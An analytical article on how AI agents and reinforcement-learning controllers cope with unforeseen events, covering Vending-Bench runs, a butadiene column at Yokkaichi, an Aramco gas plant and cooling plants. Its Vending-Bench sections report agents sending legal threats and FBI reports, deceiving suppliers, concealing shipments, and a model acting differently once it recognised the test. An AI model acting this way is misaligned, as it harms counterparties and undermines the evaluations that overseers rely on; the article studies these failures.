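The size of ReflectiChain's advantage is much less certain. Luo gives no formula for operability, which seems to be the share of steps on which the chain keeps working. The plain models' figures match 4 and 8 steps out of 30, but 88.5% does not match any whole number of steps, so the columns may be based on different numbers of runs. Luo also does not report how much results varied between runs, although identical runs in the Beer Game tests could differ greatly in cost.

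Luo also claims a 250% improvement in reward per step over the strongest language-model baseline, but doesn't report this reward for the baselines. The full system does score about 250% higher (0.184) than the same system without its world model (0.052). Removing the compliance checker instead lowered the reward even more, to −0.045. This is odd, because Luo also reports that the checker gives nearly every action the same score.

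The baselines were also weak. PPO produced only invalid actions because it couldn't interpret the rules, and each plain model acted without a world model or retraining. A company would want a comparison with a conventional optimiser that had the export ban entered as a constraint.

Luo built the simulator to study export bans, sanctions and shortages, so the kinds of shock were expected. Luo may not have foreseen their exact wording and timing, because the shocks weren't each written by hand. Every shock also has to act through the seven links and four numbers for each organisation (its stock, cash, compliance and risk). This scheme can represent a ban that cuts a link, but not an insurer refusing to cover a sea route or a port outside the network suddenly becoming the best way in.

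The most important untested case is an inaccurate world model. ReflectiChain simulates its actions in a simplified supply chain, and the test scores them in a similarly simplified one. In a real crisis, the prediction that stock will pile up could rest on last month's transit times, and the system would then reject good actions as confidently as bad ones. Luo could test this by changing the simulator's rules halfway through a run without updating the world model.

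### An agent that mistook the delivery date for the delivery

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on a much easier job over long runs of up to 2,000 messages. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In their simulation, an agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It emails wholesalers to order snacks and drinks, sets prices, and tells a second agent to load the machine.

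Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run sold nothing and ended at $476, and every model had runs that broke down. A full memory doesn't explain the breakdowns. Claude kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and across the models, the day memory filled up was almost unrelated to the day sales stopped.

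The breakdowns usually began on the delivery date given in a supplier's confirmation email. The agent assumed that morning that the goods had arrived, although they might not come until later in the day. It told the second agent to load them, got an error, and looked for an explanation. Backlund and Petersson point out that a person would have waited or checked the stock again later.

The models rarely recovered. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the business had failed, announced its closure, and then reported the continuing $2 fee as a crime to the FBI. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and then sent the supplier daily legal threats. One Gemini 2.0 Flash run did recover, after the agent noticed that it had tried to load the machine before the delivery email arrived.

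A simple check could stop this failure at each step. Suppose an agent orders 60 cans for Tuesday and the lorry is a day late.

1. On Tuesday morning, the agent counts the cans as stock because the date has come. It should count them only after a delivery notice arrives or the storage count rises. The simulation provides both.
2. The agent then orders the second agent to load 60 cans. The loading tool should compare that number with the storage count, refuse the request, and reply that storage is empty and an order is still on its way.
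3. The agent reads the error as a broken machine or a dishonest supplier. Before acting on either idea, it should list its outstanding orders and try again the next day, which costs $2.
4. The agent closes the business or threatens the supplier. A guardrail should hold any such step until a person approves it. An alarm after three days without sales would also alert somebody if the agent had just stopped working.

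The first check is enough for this delay. The later ones matter if, for example, a supplier sends the delivery notice by mistake. Freight agents run the same risk when they book a lorry for a ship's estimated arrival instead of waiting for the terminal to confirm that it has unloaded the container.

### Newer models and harder suppliers

Andon Labs made the second version of its task less predictable. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, the new test lasts a simulated year and adds late and failed deliveries, suppliers who try to exploit the agent, and customers who demand refunds. Suppliers can also go out of business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on a run in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, then found that the supplier had closed.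 As in the earlier mistake, the agent acted on something it hadn't confirmed.

Balances have risen quickly since then. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, and by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page with $15,515, plus or minus $1,074, over five runs. That is still about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn.

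A final balance doesn't show how an agent handled its deliveries. *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending test, makes the general point that final results explain little about why an agent succeeds or fails. But Astra's figures rule out an early collapse like those of 2025 in any of its five runs, because a single run ending near $500 would have made the margin of error at least $3,700. With only five runs, the true rate of collapse could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

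The newer models have also been unreliable in a different way, by deceiving suppliers. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to conceal duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol still averaged $14,428, the second-highest result. If a real company treated its suppliers this way, they might serve other customers first in the next shortage.

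### When the agent suspects that the shock is a test

A simulated shock works as a test only if the agent responds as it would to a real one. 新智元's Chinese video report *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026) relayed Andon Labs' account of a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending test and recalled details from the original paper. When a supplier went bankrupt, Claude took the bankruptcy to be staged. It was partly right, since the published description of the test warns that suppliers may fail. Claude placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and finished twelfth.

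It may have been responding more to the test than to the bankruptcy, and its low balance doesn't show which mattered more. A test might also make a model less careful. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk with the same title as the paper, Petersson (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 considering whether to skip a customer's refund because the customer was only simulated. A model that thinks nobody can be hurt may take risks in a test that it would avoid at work, or avoid risks that it would take at work.

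The three designs are still good at finding particular weaknesses. A lookup test can show that an agent stops too early, Luo's simulator can show that it freezes under a ban, and a simulated year of vending can expose a mistake that develops over months. Developers can repeat each test after a repair to see whether it worked. But like other simulators, these designs leave out whatever their builders didn't think of, and they can't show how often such events occur.

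Andon Labs has therefore also put agents in charge of real businesses, where unexpected events aren't scripted. Petersson reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000, before fixed costs, running a café in Stockholm. It ordered too much stock, and when a customer falsely claimed a 99% discount, it explained how to have the barista apply it. GPT-5.5 then took over and seemed to do better, but Gemini had managed the café during the unusual demand that followed newspaper coverage of its opening. Petersson can't rerun those weeks with a different model, so he is experimenting with turning the records of real businesses into repeatable simulations.

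## A chemical plant run by reinforcement learning since 2022

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Since January 2022, a policy trained by reinforcement learning has adjusted two valves on one of the plant's distillation columns. Yokogawa, the Japanese control-systems company that supplied the policy, calls it the first AI to control a chemical plant's equipment directly. The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022, when ENEOS bought the business. Almost everything public about the project comes from Yokogawa and the plant's owners, who benefit if it looks successful.

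### Two valves every fifteen minutes

A distillation column separates a mixture by heating it, so that substances with lower boiling points rise as vapour and the rest stay liquid. Butadiene is hard to purify this way because its boiling point is close to those of the hydrocarbons mixed with it. Some of the column's heat comes from steam, made by burning fuel in a boiler. The rest is waste heat from other processes, which is almost free but varies. If the liquid level in the column moves too far from its target, the product's quality can suffer.

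Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, published in September 2026 with Yokogawa's support, describes a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. He said operators used to adjust the two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

A PID loop corrects one quantity at a time, but here the operators had to balance two conflicting aims. Rain or snow could also cool the column suddenly. According to Yokogawa's *AI Control Learning Service* page, PID control works poorly with large disturbances and with long dead time, the delay before an adjustment has any effect. Advanced process control relies on a model of the process and, according to Yokogawa (2022), performs poorly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in the raw material and changes in machinery.

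The plant's staff had tried and failed to automate the valves with both the DCS and APC. The learned policy succeeded, but that doesn't prove that no conventional controller could. The companies have not described the earlier attempts in detail, so it is unclear whether a better process model would have solved the problem.

### How the algorithm learns from thirty trials

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology (NAIST) developed the algorithm in 2018 and named it Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). Takami, Asahizawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Real Equipment System for Process Control*, explain the version without the "factorial" part. It looks for the policy π that achieves the highest value

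V*(s) = max_π Σ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a) [r + γV*(s′)]

where the sum runs over all actions a and next states s′. V*(s) is the most reward the policy can expect to collect from state s onwards, π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action a, and r is the immediate reward. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm has no formula for p, the probability of reaching each next state, so it has to learn from trials.

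After only a few trials, an action may look best by luck. Dynamic policy programming therefore limits how much the policy changes at each update, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities. The new probability of an action is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(ηQ), where Q is the action's estimated value and η sets the size of the update. If five valve movements each start at 20% and the estimated value of one is then one unit higher than the others, its probability rises to about 40% when η is 1. An algorithm without the limit would switch to that movement entirely, even if the estimate was wrong.

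The kernel is a function that measures how similar two states are. The algorithm uses it to estimate the value of a state it has never visited from the values of similar ones, so it needs fewer trials. But with the widely used Gaussian kernel, a state far from all earlier ones has almost no similarity to any of them, so every action gets nearly the same estimated value. If the ENEOS model uses that kernel, it would still output a valve position in such a state, but with almost no basis for choosing it.

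"Factorial" means that the algorithm splits up the choice of actions, here by treating each valve separately. With five possible movements for each of ten valves, this leaves 50 movements to evaluate instead of nearly ten million combinations. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) applies the same principle in a closely related algorithm, which learned to run a simulated chemical plant. For the two valves at Yokkaichi, the reduction would be small, from 25 combinations to ten movements.

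Takami and colleagues tested the method on a real training rig with three water tanks, one above the other. The policy had to keep the bottom tank 30% full by adjusting the flow into the top one. Every two seconds it moved the valve by −3, −1, 0, 1 or 3 percentage points and received the reward

R = 0.1 × (30 − |L − 30|)

where L is the bottom tank's level in per cent. The reward is 3 at the target and 2 when the level is ten points off. Each trial began with an empty bottom tank and lasted 200 steps, so 30 trials gave the policy 6,000 valve decisions. Learning took about four hours.

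The result depended heavily on how often the policy received data. With one set of sensor readings per decision, the level never settled within the required band, and results varied widely across ten training runs. With four sets per decision, the level settled in 82 seconds, with little variation between runs. The extra readings show how the water is moving, which may explain the improvement.

A PID loop took 208 seconds to settle because it overshot the target. Takami and colleagues had tuned it by a 1942 method known for causing overshoot, so a better-tuned loop might have settled faster. Once settled, the PID loop was nearer to the target, averaging 29.96% compared with 31.36% for the learned policy. The rig has a second pipe for creating disturbances, but the paper reports only how the tank filled from empty.

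The column's policy also needed about 30 trials, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article by a Yokogawa vice-president. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), co-inventor Hiroaki Kanokogi attributes the low number to the knowledge of plant control that Yokogawa built into the algorithm. The task is also small, with only two valves to move.

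Because the policy needs so few trials, engineers can retrain it quickly when they find a fault, but its training can cover only a few different conditions. If the simulator included a jammed valve in one trial out of ten, the policy would train on that fault three times.

Once trained, the policy needs little computing power. The survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) explains that reinforcement learning does most of its computation in advance, whereas methods such as model predictive control solve an optimisation problem while the plant runs.

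### From simulator to direct control

The project ran from August 2020 to February 2022 with a subsidy from Japan's economy ministry. Yokogawa's engineers first trained the policy on a simulator of the plant. Yokogawa says the simulator was built from design information, while Control Global says the team used actual plant data. They may have used both. The difference matters because design information leaves out wear and deposits in the real equipment, while plant data reflect them but cover only conditions that have already occurred.

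Engineers then checked the policy against live data and past data, including periods when the plant had problems. They asked whether its control was stable, whether the product would meet its specification, and whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. If they couldn't explain its behaviour or its energy benefit was unclear, they trained it again. The check on past problems was probably their closest test of how the policy would handle surprises, but the companies haven't said what those problems were or how it responded.

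For the next six months, operators reviewed the policy's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS, which applied them to the column. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, they would have reviewed about 17,500. This stage lasted about five times as long as the autonomous test that followed.

The rate at which operators rejected recommendations is not public, although it would be very useful for judging the policy. If they rejected 2%, nobody would know what those 350 actions would have done to the column. At that rate, the policy would take about two similar actions a day under direct control, unless the engineers had corrected the cause by retraining.

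In the final stage, the policy sent its commands to the valves through the DCS. Fixed rules limited the policy's actions, and the existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown system remained active. Staff had a plan for AI malfunctions, and operators could switch the AI off at any time.

If the AI is switched off, operators have to control these two valves by hand, because no conventional controller had ever managed them. The fallback therefore depends on the operators' skill, which they no longer practise every 15 minutes. Yokogawa (2023) quotes Masataka Masutani of ENEOS Materials on the retirement of experienced staff, one of the problems the project was meant to ease. An operator who joined in 2023 may never have controlled the column by hand for a whole shift. Regular manual shifts would maintain the skill but use some extra steam, and the companies don't mention holding any such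 shifts.

### The first 35 days and the first year

The policy controlled the valves for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura says nobody took over manually and the column produced nothing off specification. The wording in the original announcement was slightly more cautious: "basically, no human intervention was required". The team had set the pass mark at 30 days of operation before a scheduled maintenance shutdown, which ended the run. This strengthens the test because nobody could end it early to protect a clean record.

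In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's production team recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35-day test to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. If they had been told yes, the test would have recorded a takeover even if the column was in no danger. The absence of takeovers therefore depended partly on the staff's willingness to wait.

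After the shutdown, the policy ran for most of a year through swings of about 40°C in outdoor temperature and daily changes in the raw material. The companies report stable operation and no problems.

They also say that it used 40% less steam than manual control, but according to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, this covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level. If that steam were a quarter of the column's total, for example, the overall saving would be 10%. Because the comparison is with manual control, the figure also doesn't show how much of the saving came from reinforcement learning and how much from replacing occasional adjustments with continuous ones.

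The companies' accounts also conflict on whether the AI model changed after the shutdown. Yokogawa says that the same model could remain in use after workers modified the plant during the shutdown, which would show that the policy tolerates changes in the equipment. But according to the interview with the production team, a new, more stable version started in April 2022, after the same shutdown. The old model may have worked and then been replaced anyway, or "same" may mean only the same type of model. The claim of robustness is much weaker if engineers revised the policy before using it on the modified plant.

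According to the same interview, the policy keeps the level within 5% of its target, and the staff want to reduce this to about 2%. They were working on another model and planned to return to the current one if the new one failed.

### How much four years can prove

According to Sakura, the policy had operated for more than four years without "model-related problems" by September 2026. Four years is about 35,000 hours. The rule of three gives the highest failure rate consistent with each clean record at 95% confidence.

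| Record without a failure | Hours | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 35-day test | 840 | 1 in 280 hours |
| One year | 8,760 | 1 in 2,900 hours |
| Four years | 35,040 | 1 in 11,700 hours |
| 34 years | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 hours |

After the 35-day test alone, the policy could still have been failing as often as every 12 days on average. After four years, it could still be failing as often as every 16 months. The plant would need to run for another 30 years without a failure to show a rate below one per 100,000 hours, the maximum for the lowest safety integrity level.

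Even the four-year figure is generous, because it counts maintenance shutdowns as running time and treats every version of the policy as the same one. If the current version had run for only two years, its limit would be one failure in about 5,800 hours. The phrase "model-related" may also exclude failures that matter to the plant. For example, if a level sensor broke, the model would move the valves in response to false readings, but the fault would not be in the model.

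The true failure rate may be far lower than these limits. To save steam, the policy only has to do better than the operators it replaced, and the column doesn't need to meet a safety standard. Chemical Processing reports that the column used to have occasional brief upsets but doesn't give their number. If there had been one a year, the chance of none in four years at that rate would be under 2%, so the clean record would be good evidence of an improvement.

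If the policy were to upset the column once every 16 months, and each upset could cause an accident, a safety trip that fails once in a hundred demands would reduce accidents to about one every 133 years. Sakura's rule that the AI model was "never the only safety barrier" is therefore necessary, however well the policy has performed so far.

### Whether anything unforeseen happened

ENEOS chose this column partly because weather kept disturbing it, so the seasons and the rain were part of the task from the start. Sakura said the team also looked for a process with a clear objective and useful data. The policy handled a wide range of conditions, but the engineers had expected all the ones the companies have described. The modifications during the shutdown come closest to a surprise because they could change how the column responded to a valve, but the engineers had planned them and could revise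 the model in time.

The companies describe no trip, failed sensor, stuck valve or emergency handover during the four years. Perhaps none occurred, but a column that runs all year has probably had at least one faulty instrument in that time. ENEOS may have logged such cases without counting them as problems with the model. Also, an event that happens once in ten years on average has a 67% chance of not happening in a four-year period.

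Yokogawa defines autonomous control AI as able to handle situations it has not encountered before "to a certain extent". *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious* (Koul, 2022) quotes Kanokogi as saying that the AI can control the reaction almost perfectly "under stable conditions", and that humans are still very important when disturbances cause unexpected changes. He may have been describing plants in general rather than a limit of FKDPP. He also told Hydrocarbon Processing that staff must still monitor the plant from the control room, as they do with PID and APC.

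If a level sensor stuck at the target while the real level fell, nothing would obviously prompt the policy to act. Temperatures and flows elsewhere in the column might reveal the fault, but training only with accurate sensors would not have prepared the policy to recognize it. The fixed valve limits might not help either, because each movement could be small enough to stay within them. Unlike the uncertainty margins in some cooling plants, these limits do not change in unfamiliar conditions. The column would depend on an alarm or trip with its own level sensor.

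Engineers could run this test on the simulator by freezing the reading at different moments and measuring how far the real level drifts before an alarm sounds. Researchers had already trained an agent on a simulated fault before the ENEOS project began. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) used a model of a vinyl acetate plant with built-in malfunctions. The researchers triggered a change in ethylene supply pressure, and had the agent use seven sensor readings to reset the target of a PID loop in response.

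ENEOS could also learn more from the past four years of operation. A count of how often operators switched the policy off, and why, would show whether the clean record depended on their help. A count of how often the fixed limits blocked a command would be just as useful. If this happened every week, the column's stability would be partly due to the limits.

The record applies best to similar processes, where a person has minutes to respond and independent protection is already in place. The production team wants to use the AI next in the plant's polymerisation unit, which turns butadiene into rubber, but expects this to be difficult. Polymerisation releases heat, and heat speeds up the reaction, so an error there can grow much faster than a drift in liquid level.

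### Several agents at a Saudi gas plant

Yokogawa has since used FKDPP on a larger process at Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several coordinated agents directly control the removal of acid gases. An amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from the raw gas, and steam then drives them out so that the plant can reuse the solution. Too much steam wastes energy, while too little can leave poisonous hydrogen sulphide in the gas the plant sells.

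The companies report using 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, with a large drop in manual intervention. They describe these as initial results from an evaluation that was still under way in October 2025. They didn't specify in the announcement how long the measurements lasted or how often operators still had to intervene.

In its short account of the testing, Yokogawa says it trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated their reliability, and connected them to the plant's control system and existing safety functions. It introduced them in three phases, starting with parts of the process. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the simulator tests covered a wide range of disturbances and checked how the agents behaved near operating limits. But the article doesn't list the disturbances or say how often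 the agents failed. It also claims that FKDPP agents can adapt to scenarios outside their training, but omits Yokogawa's qualification "to a certain extent".

Several agents can interfere with one another, a risk that the single model at Yokkaichi largely avoids. For example, one agent might reduce the flow of amine to save pumping power, and another might reduce the steam because there is less amine to clean. Each change is safe by itself, but together they could leave too much hydrogen sulphide in the gas. In the Beer Game, too, agents reacting to each other's decisions magnified small differences. Training the Fadhili agents together could prevent this, but the announcement doesn't explain how they are coordinated. A good test would be to freeze one agent's output in the simulator while the others keep running.

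War reached the Gulf about four months after the announcement, and no public account describes how the agents performed during it. According to Zawya's *Aramco says major projects on track despite regional tensions*, from March 2026, Aramco aims to complete a large expansion of the Fadhili plant in 2027. If the expansion changes the flows through the acid gas unit, it could test the agents much as the modifications did at Yokkaichi, but Aramco would need to say whether it retrained them first.

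Yokogawa is also making the technology easier to install. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes a newer procedure in which deep learning generates the simulator from two years of a plant's records, so engineers don't have to build it by hand. In November 2026, the company began selling a version of its control system with AI functions as standard, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026).

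If many plants used FKDPP, each would run its own policy, trained on its own simulator, so clean records at the other plants would not rule out a flaw in one plant's policy. But the plants' combined running hours would grow quickly, and their records could show how often the method produces a bad policy if customers told Yokogawa about every takeover and trip and the company published the totals.

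## Cooling plants run by a controller that avoids uncertain actions

A cooling controller from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, stays further from its limits when its predictions are less certain, whereas the policy at Yokkaichi works within fixed valve limits. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind and Google tested the controller with Trane, a building controls supplier. The trials are old for this field, but the paper reports what went wrong more openly than most.

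### Alternate days at two sites

Large buildings often cool their air with chilled water. Chillers, which work like big refrigerators, move heat from the returning warm water into a second loop of water. Cooling towers outside get rid of that heat, mostly by evaporation. Running the towers harder uses more fan power but reduces the power the chillers need, and the best balance changes with the weather and how much cooling the building needs.

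The two trial sites were a university plant that cools several campus buildings and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Trane's existing controller ran both plants with written rules. Every five minutes, the learned controller could reset up to 12 targets and switches, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. Handwritten rules still decided how many chillers to run, because a chiller may not switch on and off more than once in two hours and the learned models predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

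The two controllers alternated daily for about three months at each site. Since a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. The team discarded the two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it kept within the comfort and equipment limits about as often as the old rules did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* assigns the 9% to the university and the 13% to the commercial building, but only because the paper introduces the sites in that order.

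This comparison is much fairer than comparing one year's bills with the previous year's, and Trane had tuned its rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat. However, both trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and the savings shrank in hot weather and at high load, when the machines run near capacity and the controller has few options. The engineers also changed the software during the trials, so the results average several versions. Luo and colleagues could not measure which features helped, because each variant would have needed its own long trial. They also give no margin of error for the savings.

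The energy figure also covers only the chiller plant. Warmer chilled water saves chiller power, but the fans inside the building may have to work harder to deliver the same cooling. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) shows how measuring only part of a building can overstate savings. In a simulated building, a new controller cut the cost of heating one zone by $1.83 over five cold days. Heating the zone next door, which lost heat to the first, cost $1.21 more, so the building saved only $0.62. The paper reports that 46 of 80 field-trial papers on commercial buildings covered only part of a building, and that none of the 46 accounted for this heat flow. The Trane trials avoid that error because they controlled whole chiller plants, but their effect on fan energy is still unknown.

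### Choosing the cheapest action that passes

At each decision, the controller works as follows:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obey 59 fixed rules, such as a minimum water temperature.
2. Ten neural networks each predict the energy that every combination would use over the next 15 minutes. They also predict the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained measurements would reach.
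3. For each prediction, the controller calculates the average of the ten answers, μ, and their standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the networks disagree.
4. Where a measurement must stay below a limit u, the controller discards every combination for which μ + ασ is above u. The number α sets the size of the safety margin.
5. From the combinations that remain, it picks the one with the lowest energy use, again adding α times the disagreement.
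6. If no combination remains, Trane's rules take over.

Suppose the water must stay below 10°C. The networks predict an average of 9.2°C for action A, with an uncertainty of 0.2°C, and 9.0°C for action B, with an uncertainty of 0.9°C. If the controller adds twice the uncertainty to each prediction, A counts as 9.6°C and passes. B counts as 10.8°C, so the controller rejects it, even if it would save more energy and though its average prediction is cooler.

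The real controller used a margin of only one unit, so B would count as 9.9°C and pass. If the errors followed a bell curve with the stated spread, B would break the limit about 13% of the time and A almost never. A wider margin lowers that risk but rules out more energy-saving actions.

Searching so many combinations raises the risk of choosing one that breaks a temperature limit. Running less equipment usually saves energy and warms the water, so the combinations that the networks wrongly predict will stay within the limit also tend to have low predicted energy use. If the networks make this error for just one combination in 1,000, there are 100 bad ones among 100,000, and the combination with the lowest predicted energy use may well be one of them.

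In 5% of its decisions, or about 14 a day, the controller collects new data by favouring settings whose energy use is uncertain but promising. Those settings must still pass the pessimistic test on the limits.

### When ten models are wrong together

All ten networks have the same design and are trained on the same records. They differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. Disagreement among them can show that the data are sparse, but it may not reveal an error that the data cause all ten to make.

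Luo and colleagues ran into this kind of problem because they began with less than a year of records from Trane's rules, which always respond to the same conditions in the same way, so many settings hardly changed. The networks often learned to predict from the weather, the load and other readings without using the settings at all. Their predictions fitted the records well but were useless for choosing an action.

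Suppose the invented plant's records always show two pumps running, and the controller evaluates running just one. All ten networks ignore the number of pumps, so changing it can't make their predictions differ. They predict between 9.1°C and 9.3°C, with an uncertainty of 0.1°C. After adding a margin of twice the uncertainty, the controller treats the action as 9.4°C and allows it, but with one pump the water actually reaches 12°C. Luo and colleagues don't say how much their networks' predictions differed at that stage.

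The team caught the fault by testing the networks on a few dozen relationships that cooling engineers already understood. For example, two chillers use more power than one at a load of 200 tons but less at 800 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kW). For each test, the team changed one setting in a recorded situation and checked whether the prediction moved in the right direction by about the right amount. The engineers then cut the inputs from 176 measurements to 50 and gave each group of predictions only the settings and readings relevant to it. The average error got worse, which they accepted because the networks now responded properly to the settings.

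Even then, the networks failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps, which use a lot of power, affected energy use. One remedy was to train only on data from days when the learned controller ran the plant, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much data. The new data were more useful because the settings varied, but they accumulated slowly, at around 300 examples a day.

These tests probably protected against shared errors better than the tenfold prediction did, but they cover only relationships that an engineer thought to check. Luo and colleagues claim that the controller will stay within its temperature and flow limits only if its predictions are correct. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) similarly warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that an electricity grid controller that satisfies every limit in theory may still break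 some in operation because the model differs from the real system.

### Faulty sensors, fouled chillers and hot weather

The networks may still agree when a sensor is stuck at an ordinary reading, in which case the margin stays narrow while the water warms up. Luo and colleagues found stuck sensors in the plants' data, along with sudden jumps, impossible values and mismatched units. Automatic checks caught many of these faults during operation, but engineers found others only by watching the controller closely or after it had lost control of the plant. The system fills short gaps in the readings with an earlier value, which is sensible for a brief dropout but makes a failed sensor appear to be giving steady readings during the gap.

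The controller also learned to work around miscalibrated sensors. In one case, the main supply water had to stay at or below 45°F (7.2°C), and a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the main one. The controller set the chiller to 47°F, and the main sensor showed 45°F. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements the controller discovered. It is an improvement if the main sensor is right, but if that sensor reads 2°F too low, the water is actually at 47°F, which is over the limit.

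The same trick can fail once a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, because a target of 47°F then produces water at 47°F. The networks retrain every day on all the accumulated data, but after two months of operation, a week of readings from the recalibrated sensor would make up only about a tenth of the total. Instacart faced the same tradeoff between using recent data and having enough data in 2020. In the cooling plant, the main sensor would at least show the breach within minutes, and Trane's rules would take over if the breach exceeded the tolerated amount.

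Equipment changes pose a similar problem. Scale, dirt and corrosion reduce a chiller's capacity over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once. Daily retraining can probably follow the slow decline. After the cleaning, the readings may look ordinary while the same settings have a different effect, and ten networks trained on the dirty chiller could all predict the old effect.

The method is better suited to record heat. Networks tend to extrapolate differently from one another when inputs lie far outside their training data, so their predictions should disagree more, widening the margins and causing more actions to fail the test. Luo and colleagues ran their trials across a range of outdoor temperatures but do not report trying the controller in extreme heat.

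### Handing back to the old rules

Trane's rules ran each plant by default, and the learned controller could act only after an operator switched it on. Control returned to Trane's rules automatically if no combination passed the tests, or if a measurement broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount. The second trigger works only after a limit has been crossed, which is acceptable for slightly warm water but would not be for a dangerous pressure. Staff at Trane or on the DeepMind and Google team could also switch the controller off, and Trane then had to turn it back on by hand.

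This fallback is stronger than the manual one at Yokkaichi. Because the two controllers alternated daily, each site made roughly 45 handovers in each direction over three months. These handovers were planned, though, and one made during a fault may start from a state that the old rules rarely produce.

Some handbacks happened because the building managers' limits contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action, even though there was no danger. The managers had never before had to write down all their limits precisely. The engineers also noticed actions taken under Trane's rules that the learned controller was not allowed to take, and they worked with Trane to relax the relevant limits.

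Luo and colleagues don't report how often control went back to the old rules, or under what conditions. If it happened mostly on hot afternoons, the rules would have handled the hardest hours and the savings would have come from the easier ones. Switching to the rules also doesn't help with faults that affect both controllers, such as a stuck sensor or failed chillers.

### Is Google's system reinforcement learning?

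Google developed the method in its own data centres, where AI first recommended cooling settings to staff. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports that these recommendations saved around 40% of the energy used for cooling. In the next version, the AI controlled the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that this version's improvement over past performance rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. Its developers had deliberately restricted it to a narrower range of conditions, which may be why it saved less than the recommendations had. A comparison with past performance is weaker than one between alternate days, because the weather, the equipment and the servers' workload can all change.

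Gamble and Gao describe eight safety mechanisms. The system eliminates actions in which it has low confidence, then checks the chosen action in the cloud and again at the data centre against local limits. If the system still breaks a limit, control passes gradually to a neutral state to prevent sudden changes.

Press reports such as ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* called this reinforcement learning, but Gamble and Gao never use the term. They describe neural networks that predict the effects of possible actions and a program that picks the best action within the limits. That description fits predictive control with a learned model equally well. The economics survey therefore does not count Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public first-hand source shows that they use it, though it does count the Trane trials.

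The survey is perhaps too strict here. Luo and colleagues, who include DeepMind and Google staff, write that their "core RL algorithm" is similar to the one that cools Google's data centres. This is first-hand evidence, but it is only one sentence and doesn't explain how Google trained the earlier system. Reinforcement learning and predictive control are also closely related. The Trane controller searches over predictions at every step, much as predictive control does, and the case for calling it reinforcement learning is that it uses the results of its own decisions to improve the next day's policy. The label matters little for reliability, because either kind of controller can fail when its predictions are wrong for actions that are rare in the records.

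### Learned cooling in 2025 and 2026

In a more recent trial, described in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on stored records and let it control the units that blow cold air towards the servers in a large commercial data centre. Each unit has a fan speed and a water valve, so a room with 11 units has 22 settings. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, the policy cut the cooling system's energy use by 14% to 21% without breaking any safety or operating limit. The team made these measurements itself, and several of its members work for Global Data Solutions.

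After 2,000 hours without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as one every 667 hours, or about every 28 days, at 95% confidence. The team ran its full comparison with other methods on a small test rig with 22 servers because violations were unacceptable at the production site.

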